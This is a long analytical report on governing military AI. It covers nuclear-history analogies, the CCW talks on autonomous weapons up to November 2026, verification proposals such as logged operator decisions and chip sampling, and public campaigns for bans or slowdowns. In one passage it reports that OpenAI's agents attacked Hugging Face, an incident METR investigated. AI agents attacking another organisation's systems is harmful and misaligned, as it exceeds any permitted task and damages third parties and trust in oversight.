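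Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that few uses of the analogy require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn about what failed, and to make radical proposals easier to discuss, because American leaders once seriously considered giving up their monopoly on the bomb.

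The physicist Leo Szilard tried to control the atomic bomb before it existed, by persuading other physicists in 1939 to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. A team in Paris published its results anyway. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, judges that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord argues from the presence of Soviet spies in the American bomb project that if secrets leaked even under that level of security, the leader in a race to build powerful AI can't count on a long lead. The leader therefore can't put off safety work until just before the end.

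The Baruch Plan suggests that a rule which preserves one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. A treaty that let states keep their existing AI weapons but banned new ones would look unfair for the same reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, think that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar bargain over AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, governments that want to act early may still have to wait for a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are somewhat more hopeful, show that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb made proposals respectable that would normally have seemed naive. On their account, the best time to make a rule is soon after a shock, however old the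 technology is.

Nuclear history is a poorer guide to enforcement. Tucker explains why governments can control the material for a bomb. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium don't exist in nature, are difficult to make, have few civilian uses and give off radiation that inspectors can detect from a distance. Germs are the opposite in every respect, and AI is closer to germs, since anyone who has a trained model can easily copy it and use it for ordinary work. The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Some of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips. Baker thinks this could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips give off no radiation and controlling them does little once someone has released a finished model.

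Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the nuclear age happened only once. Historians can't rerun 1946 with a more generous American offer, so nobody knows whether the Baruch Plan failed because of its terms or because no plan could have succeeded.

### The case against early rules

A critic can accept that AI weapons are dangerous and still oppose early rules, because people who don't understand a technology tend to regulate the wrong part of it. The 1899 promise covered only gas in projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, German soldiers released gas from cylinders into the wind, and Germany could argue that it had followed the rule as written. *Architecture Without an Architect* cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of over-extension. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) recalls that people were debating whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash while engineers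 were still testing the cars. A treaty on military AI written in 2015 would probably have covered only robots that attack without approval, and so missed software such as Lavender.

Early rules can also protect whoever is already ahead. Watts interprets the Church's 1139 ban on the crossbow as partly an attempt to protect mounted nobles from a weapon that common soldiers could use against them. Compliance costs can similarly protect large companies from smaller ones. A $2 million safety test would take 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Large AI companies that ask for regulation may be sincere, but they would also gain from it.

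Finally, early rules can stop useful work. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI regulation mathematically and finds that rules that deter more unsafe behaviour often also slow companies down where the risk is low. The same could happen in war. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for out-of-date intelligence. A broad ban on AI in targeting would also have banned that function.

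The best reply to all three objections is that governments can revise a rule or let it expire. Suppose that only 3 of the early rule's 10 units of cost fall before governments learn whether the danger is real, and that the rule lapses if it isn't. The early rule then costs 3 if the danger is false and 10 if it is real, when 30 units of harm also remain. It is better than waiting when

3(1 − *p*) + 40*p* < 55*p*, or *p* > 1/6.

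The threshold was 2/5 without the expiry date, so provisional rules can be worth making at much lower odds. This fits Collingridge's preference for policies that people can correct.

Treaties are much harder to revise than national regulations, and an expiry date can work against the people who wanted the rule. The balloon ban ran out just as bombing from the air was becoming practical. Each government could decide whether to renew it, and four military powers did not. The 1968 nuclear treaty also had a limited term, of 25 years, but a majority of its members could extend it for all of them, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Members may still withdraw, but they have to give three months' notice and explain why, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A provisional treaty on AI weapons would be safer if a majority could extend it for every member, because a government that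 wanted the weapon would have to leave openly instead of letting the rule lapse.

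## What rules for military AI exist, and why has no treaty been agreed?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Armies that use it must still obey the laws of war, and a few governments have written extra rules for their own forces. But states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on any new binding limit. Several powerful states don't want one, and compliance would be hard to check because military AI looks much like any other software.

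### Twelve years to reach a text

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up a formal group of government experts at their review conference in December 2016. Campaigners hoped that the next review conference, in 2021, would start negotiations on a treaty, but governments agreed only to ten more days of expert meetings. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

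In 2023 governments asked the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use *instrument* to mean any written agreement, binding or voluntary. The experts could therefore draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. This made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part but postponed the main dispute.

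The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

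日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the text. Under the text, states should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust a machine too readily. People remain responsible for using the weapon and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine.

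The group could not agree to ban anything new. According to the same report, the Red Cross complained that a ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had broad support but was left out of the final version. Austria's delegate told a meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not name them, but Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, identifies the United States and Russia. Løvold also repeats a remark made to the *Washington Post* that the text suffered "death by a thousand paper cuts". He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's complaint supports his account that the text was weakened late.

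Some governments accepted the text but put on record that they thought it required little. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. A government could meet that standard by describing whatever it already does as human control.

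### Who wants a treaty?

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained.

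The Red Cross later cited this "call by 163 states" when it urged governments to agree a binding treaty. But the number overstates support for such a treaty, because "instrument" again leaves open whether the result would be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules in November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through that month's conference. The General Assembly can also pass resolutions by majority, while a single objection can stop a decision in the CCW.

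Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest route to a treaty, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (an addition to the convention that binds the states that join it) by the end of that year. They did not list the weapons the protocol should ban. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, suggested taking until 2028.

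The United States wanted a voluntary text and up to five years to work on it. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about flexibility is reasonable because treaties are hard to revise, but it would be more persuasive if the proposed timetable were shorter.

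| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Mandate adopted in November | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### Five days and a night in November

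The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reports by NPR and Politico that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and later kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates avoided Russia's veto by meeting informally. The final document records that they adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. It doesn't name the states responsible, so the evidence against Russia comes from diplomats who spoke to reporters.

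Russia was one of several countries that resisted a treaty. Reuters lists the United States and Israel as opponents, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. The seven countries and their supporters softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference asked the experts to "elaborate" an instrument.

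Under the new mandate, the experts must set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs to develop further. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. They will work by consensus, so any state that opposes a treaty can block that recommendation. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027.

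Officials were more pleased than campaigners. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. She stressed that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

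The diplomat's judgement seems about right. The experts previously had to collect elements of an instrument and must now write one, with a deadline three years earlier than the Americans had proposed for a report. But nobody gave up the position that had prevented a treaty. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to a desire for military advantage and status, which another two years of meetings won't remove.

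Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No opponent could then block the text, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty can still influence countries that refuse to join. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But it had little need for mines in most of its wars, and it may need autonomous drones much more.

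### Rules outside the convention

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every attack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A later administration can also rewrite the directive without approval from Congress or other countries.

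In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. These countries promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is voluntary, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. An early version included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other countries signed up.

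A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has not won the great powers' agreement either. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign the declaration at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and is the most detailed AI law in the world, but it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the Act covers only the hospitals' use. The exemption exists because member states wanted to keep control of their own defence.

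Two newer agreements, both from September 2026, are also weak. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. None of these measures limits what an army may do with a company's model. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an AI agent enters the wrong network, but it doesn't stop either country from building such agents.

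### Electricity or a weapon?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a deeper explanation for the lack of a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. An army can use it to steer a drone, sort photographs or organise supplies. A ban on military AI would therefore prohibit a technology used in nearly everything a modern army does. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, from Project Ploughshares, a group that supports regulation, concedes that few states will prohibit capabilities they see as the future of warfare.

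Horowitz also expected AI developed by companies to spread quickly between countries, leaving the leader only a short advantage. A short advantage makes winning a race less valuable, which should make restraint easier. But the quick spread also increases the number of countries a treaty would have to include. Dozens of countries can already build useful military AI, far more than the handful of governments that could have settled the rules for nuclear weapons in 1946.

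The objection is decisive against a treaty on AI as a whole, but hardly anyone in Geneva is proposing one. It is weaker against a treaty on particular weapons. Governments have never restricted electricity, but they have banned some weapons that depend on it, such as blinding lasers. To make the case against a narrower treaty, critics must show that governments couldn't separate the banned weapon from permitted uses of the same technology.

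### Secrets and inspections

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a technology's civilian uses do not by themselves prevent arms control. In their view, it matters more how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy.

If inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need closer inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely integrated, those inspections expose more military and commercial secrets. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when both conditions hold. The examples in this table illustrate the idea, and not all of them come from the paper.

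| | Limited integration | Wide integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Arms control is easiest, because states can check from a distance. *Example: long-range missile silos* | Arms control is possible if states can check without entering many sites. *Example: battleships* |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspectors need close access, but only to a few places. *Example: uranium enrichment* | Inspectors need close access almost everywhere, so states refuse. *Example: tools for cyberattack* |

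The first table in the discussion of rivalry can show why honest governments might refuse inspections. Two rivals that both hold back get 3 points each, and two that both build get 2. If inspections cost each side *d* points in exposed secrets, joint restraint is worth only 3 − *d*. An agreement is then better than an arms race only when

3 − *d* > 2, or *d* < 1.

Satellites can count missile silos while revealing little else, so *d* is close to zero. If inspectors had to search thousands of military computers for forbidden software, *d* might be 1.5, and both sides would prefer the arms race even if neither planned to cheat. Fewer inspections would lower *d* but also the chance of catching a cheat, so the penalty for cheating would have to be larger.

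Most military AI belongs with cyberattack tools, in the worst of the four positions. Software that recognises tanks can be retrained to recognise tractors, and a program that summarises intelligence runs on the same computers as one that summarises invoices. An inspector can often identify a drone as a weapon but can't tell by looking at it whether it needs a pilot, and a software update could remove or add that need soon after the inspection.

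The largest AI models are an exception, because training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much power as a city. Outsiders can find these data centres but can't tell what the chips are doing. Inspecting this training would therefore be more like inspecting uranium enrichment, which requires close access to a limited number of sites. Companies would still worry about their secrets, because the same computers also serve paying customers.

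Vaynman and Volpe explain why verified agreements are difficult, but governments sometimes cooperate without checking each other. Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's nuclear command system, yet both promised in 2024 to keep their own systems under human control. Neither seems to gain by breaking that promise, though either might gain by breaking one about drones.

### Ban a use, whatever the method

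A treaty could avoid this difficulty by prohibiting a use without mentioning AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. It covers any toxic chemical, including newly invented ones, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. A town may therefore treat its water with chlorine, but an army may not use it as a weapon.

A similar rule could forbid weapons that select people as targets, as the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want. It would still allow missile defences and would not burden companies that make ordinary software. It would also cover methods nobody has thought of yet, which helps with the problem Collingridge described, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on.

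A ban on particular uses of military AI is hard to verify because nobody can see a forbidden use until it happens, and perhaps not even then. A drone's wreckage may show that it carried recognition software, but not whether the software or a pilot chose the target. Chemical weapons inspectors have an easier task because they can visit factories and analyse samples. The laws of war also forbid acts that nobody can inspect for in advance, such as deliberate attacks on hospitals, and rely on investigation afterwards. Those laws are still worth having, but a government that fears its rival will cheat is unlikely to give up an effective weapon if its only safeguard is an investigation after the fact.

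### Require human control

A requirement for human control has wide support partly because governments disagree about what it means. The weakest version requires only that a person decide to launch a weapon, so an army could satisfy it with a drone that searches a whole district for soldiers by itself. A stronger version requires that person to choose each target, and the strongest also requires that they have enough time and information to reject it.

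In a 2013 paper, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with the stronger versions. For every attack, the weapon's control station would record what the operator saw and did. The army would keep the record secret but immediately give an outside body its *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. If someone later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, investigators could ask for that one record and recalculate the code.

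This is a clever answer to Vaynman and Volpe's problem because inspectors would see the evidence for one attack without searching all of an army's computers. But the code proves only that nobody has changed the record since the army submitted it. The army could fake the record before submitting it or leave some attacks out. Even an accurate log can't show how carefully an officer considered a target, though it could show that the officer approved it in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender's suggestions.

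Jamming is also a practical obstacle to a treaty. A rule that required a working radio link until impact would forbid the drones that Ukraine finds most useful, and Ukraine would not accept it during a war. A rule that a person must select the target before the link fails would be easier to accept. It would let the software finish an attack but not begin a new one.

### Watch the computers

Other researchers have proposed monitoring the chips that train the most capable models. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that these chips occasionally save a copy of the numbers inside the model they are training. The chips' owner would report how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check the saved copies against the report. They would need to visit only a sample of the chips.

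Sampling makes this surprisingly cheap. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, the chance that inspectors would catch at least one of them in a random sample of *k* chips is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

A sample of 299 gives a 95% chance, whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about every chip and that the country can't predict which ones they will choose. It doesn't cover undeclared chips, so a monitoring agreement would also need to trace chips from the few factories that make them.

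Progress in software would weaken the system over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the same performance would need only 1/64 of the computing, and training a model might fall below a limit it would once have exceeded. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary businesses.

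Chip inspections would also miss many weapons, because an army can train the software that guides a small drone on a few chips and run it on a cheap computer inside the aircraft. Inspections could therefore support a treaty limiting models that could help with major cyberattacks or engineered diseases, but not the treaty on autonomous weapons that governments have spent twelve years discussing.

### Build defences instead

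In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting less effort into limiting access to AI and more into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harmful uses and recover from them. They doubt that governments can keep capable models out of reach as the cost of building them falls. They also worry that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. If everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could cause trouble everywhere.

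They think the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. An AI system asked to write a polite email from a bank may be unable to distinguish a bank's request from a thief's. But the email service can check the sender, the links and the number of copies, and the bank can refuse a suspicious payment. Both defences also work against a thief who writes the email without AI. Similarly, monitoring a city's sewage for diseases makes it safer from both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

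Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and the competition works differently. Their remedy therefore applies most directly to criminals and terrorists, but parts of it extend to war. A country can put nets over its roads and keep manual controls in its power stations without a treaty or any trust in its rivals, which is a considerable advantage after the result in Geneva.

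Their critics reply that some attacks move faster than any defence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Several governments now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of finding a new threat. If cases doubled every week and nothing slowed the spread, 100 cases would become about two million in those 100 days. Masks and cleaner indoor air could help sooner because they don't depend on identifying the germ, but a country must have prepared them in advance.

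In cybersecurity, better AI might favour attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this possibility in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In a simple version of their argument, a program has *n* hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *f* of them independently. Defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. The average number that attackers can still use is

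*nf*(1 − *f*).

If a network has 100 flaws, attackers can use the ones they find and defenders miss. That leaves them 9 when each side finds 10%, 25 when each finds half, and about 1 when each finds 99%. So giving everyone a better tool can make networks less safe before it makes them much safer. If repairs take years, the dangerous period lasts longer.

This suggests that access limits can be useful even if they eventually fail. A company that gives defenders a powerful model several months before everyone else lets them find and fix software flaws while attackers have weaker tools. The case for delay is even stronger for models that could help people make a dangerous germ, because vaccines and cleaner air take longer to provide than a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that delay is wasted if nobody uses it to build defences.

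Resilience helps least when a government turns autonomous weapons on its own people. They can't count on the state attacking them to provide nets, jammers or warnings, and software companies have no flaw to fix when the drones work as their owner intended. Limits on who may buy these weapons would protect people better, but the governments most likely to misuse them may also be able to make their own.

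## How has the case been put to the public, and what has it changed?

Most people who know the argument about weaponised AI met it in an open letter, a film or an opinion column. Some of the people behind these want governments to ban or limit a kind of weapon, while others want the whole industry to slow down. A government could agree to either one without the other, but campaigners often support both with the same examples.

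### Calls to ban a weapon

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a letter signed by more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and other public figures, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The signatories warned that if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race was almost inevitable, and that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban would still allow missile defences and drones whose targets a person chooses.

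The comparison with the Kalashnikov was right about price, as Ukraine's cheap attack drones have shown. It is less encouraging for supporters of a treaty, because no government has managed to control the rifle. If autonomous weapons are really like it, a ban has to come before mass production. The signatories also cited a more hopeful precedent, the support of chemists and biologists for the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

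In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Musk, wrote to the governments in the CCW. They called autonomous weapons a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and a Pandora's box that would be hard to close. They asked governments only "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", though newspapers reported that the founders wanted a ban.

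That November the institute released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film it had made with Stuart Russell, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill American politicians, as well as students who had shared a political video. Russell says at the end that the film shows only existing technologies, combined and made smaller.

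Paul Scharre replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the plot requires governments to mass-produce such drones, lose control of them and find no defence against them. Nine years later he looks largely right, though governments buy cheap attack drones by the million to fight other armies.

Russell reached another large audience in 2021 with the BBC's Reith Lectures, the second of which was about war. A lecture suited him better than the film had, because his main argument is about how many weapons one person could launch.

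Two popes have made the moral case. In 2024 Francis told the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo XIV complained in his peace message for January 2026 that political and military leaders were avoiding responsibility by handing such decisions to machines. He took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about factory workers in 1891, so he tends to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution rather than the atomic bomb. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reports that he has also warned of "new forms of slavery".

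The narrowest request came from Edward Markey, an American senator, in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He wanted a law to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons, and argued that the United States had ignored Robert Oppenheimer's appeals for international control of the bomb. Just before the November 2026 Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, but neither they nor Markey asked developers to stop improving chatbots.

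### Calls to slow AI down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a different kind of letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Interest then faded. People had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

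Public debate about the dangers of AI resumed in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

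Many people in the industry supported an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to lead in creating an international body that would deliberately slow AI development, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. It also proposed tighter controls on chips and a deal with China that would ban dangerous uses of AI such as designing biological weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

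Politicians and columnists took up the call, usually with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Des Browne, in his RUSI commentary, asks Britain to prohibit superintelligent AI at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and found it extremely unlikely. AI scientists today, he writes, "are telling us the opposite". But unlike the physicists, who could calculate the risk from known physics, AI researchers have only opinions to go on. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a 2023 survey of AI experts that produced an alarming median estimate of a 5% chance that superintelligence, if anyone built it, would kill or permanently disempower humanity within 100 years.

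Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, wants research to slow down but not stop. He recalls the letter that Leo Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed in 1939, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. This precedent does not help his case, because the two physicists also urged Roosevelt to speed up American research since Germany might build a bomb first. Their letter helped to start the programme that built the atomic bomb.

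In the column that The Irish Times reprinted, Martin Wolf proposes an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China. He finds "one piece of good news" in people's fear of the disruption ahead, because that fear might create an opportunity for regulation.

Others have compared AI with everyday products rather than bombs. In *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, Richard Hermer draws on his two years as Britain's attorney general to call for international rules and a slowdown. He writes that nobody could sell a toaster with a 10% chance of electrocuting its owner. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. He asked for independent evaluators, compulsory incident reports and an "emergency brake", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*.

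These comparisons are easy to remember and, unlike the nuclear ones, make regulation sound ordinary. But a safety inspector can test a thousand toasters and count the faults, and no such test supports Hermer's 10% figure. The comparisons don't fit one of his own examples, a terrorist who designs a biological weapon, because the product would be doing exactly what its user wanted. Rules on who may buy explosives would be a closer match. Appliance laws also don't govern what armies may do.

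### Is the alarm a distraction?

Some critics, including Jacobin in its introduction to an interview with Robert Sparrow, complain that talk of future doom hides present killing. Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts the first kind of request without needing the second. The columnist Michael Hiltzik makes a similar complaint about harms outside war in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

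Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is decent evidence that people can worry about both at once. The experiments didn't cover drones or target lists, and they can't show how editors and ministers use their limited time. Jacobin also interviewed Sparrow when it did because the panic gave the magazine a reason to ask him about drones.

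In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) objects instead that once everybody is talking about a subject, the chance of a rational decision is close to zero. He calls the rush to slow down "nonrational". He also asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Four gave estimates, none above about 10%, and the fifth gave no estimate of its own but cited researchers who go above 50%. Ferguson counts that last figure as a model's own estimate when he gives the models' range as below 10% to above 50%. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence anyway, since it is built from what people have already written.

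Ferguson objects to the rush, but he does not doubt the danger. He tells readers to ignore the young researchers and look at what the models have done. In June he had argued for arms control like that of the Cold War in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026).

Mark Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, looks in detail at Amodei's claim about five cases in which researchers used Claude to modify viruses. In one, they worked on helping a dangerous bird flu spread between mammals. Several biologists were unimpressed. Kristian Andersen, a virologist, said many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening names, and disliked the idea of a company deciding which experiments may go on. Drew Endy of Stanford judged chatbots to have made only a modest difference to the risk so far, which fits the small and uncertain benefit that Hong and colleagues measured in beginners.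 Honigsbaum says he is in no position to judge the wider prophecies, but thinks a real risk can still attract hype.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that civilisation would collapse because of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and observes that it is still here. It concedes that each prediction must be judged separately. The list proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to compile it if one of the predictions had fully come true, and because some warnings led people to reduce the danger.

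Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, uses the record of past predictions to argue the other side. He says the people who made wild predictions about AI have been right for ten years, while the reasonable sceptics have been wrong. He has a point about capabilities, but forecasting that models would learn to write software is a different skill from forecasting that they will kill people, and no one has a record yet on the second.

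### Do companies gain from alarm?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says journalists rarely question where the frightening numbers come from because they assume that the people who build the technology must know best. He describes a television interviewer who only gasped when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate above 10% "not unreasonable".

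Other critics question the companies' motives. The former White House adviser David Sacks accused Amodei and Sam Altman of wanting competition law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) warns of an oligopoly that would crush open models. On the left, the law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), notes that the companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state laws. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, likens their proposals to Meta's self-governance schemes, which began around 2018 and in her view served mainly to hold off the government.

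The critics disagree about the companies' motive. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist quoted by Honigsbaum, thinks that companies talk about imaginary bioweapons to evade regulation, while Sacks thinks they do it to obtain regulation. Both could be right if the companies want weak rules to prevent strong ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has said that he favours a "lighter touch".

Some of the evidence for this charge is poor. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites the draft prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American law requires a company selling shares to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have insisted on the warning regardless of its marketing value. The requests for legal immunity are much better evidence, because a company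 that feared only catastrophe would not need immunity from state consumer laws.

A warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, but the motive affects how much weight the warning deserves without other support. Claims that outsiders have checked therefore deserve the most weight. METR independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, whereas no outsider can check Hubinger's 10% figure.

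### What polls have asked

The polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries how they feel about using autonomous weapons in war. Its interviewers first explained that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones with human operators, and that the United Nations was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications".

| Survey | Countries | Opposed, on average |
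|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% |
| Late 2020 | 28 | 62% |

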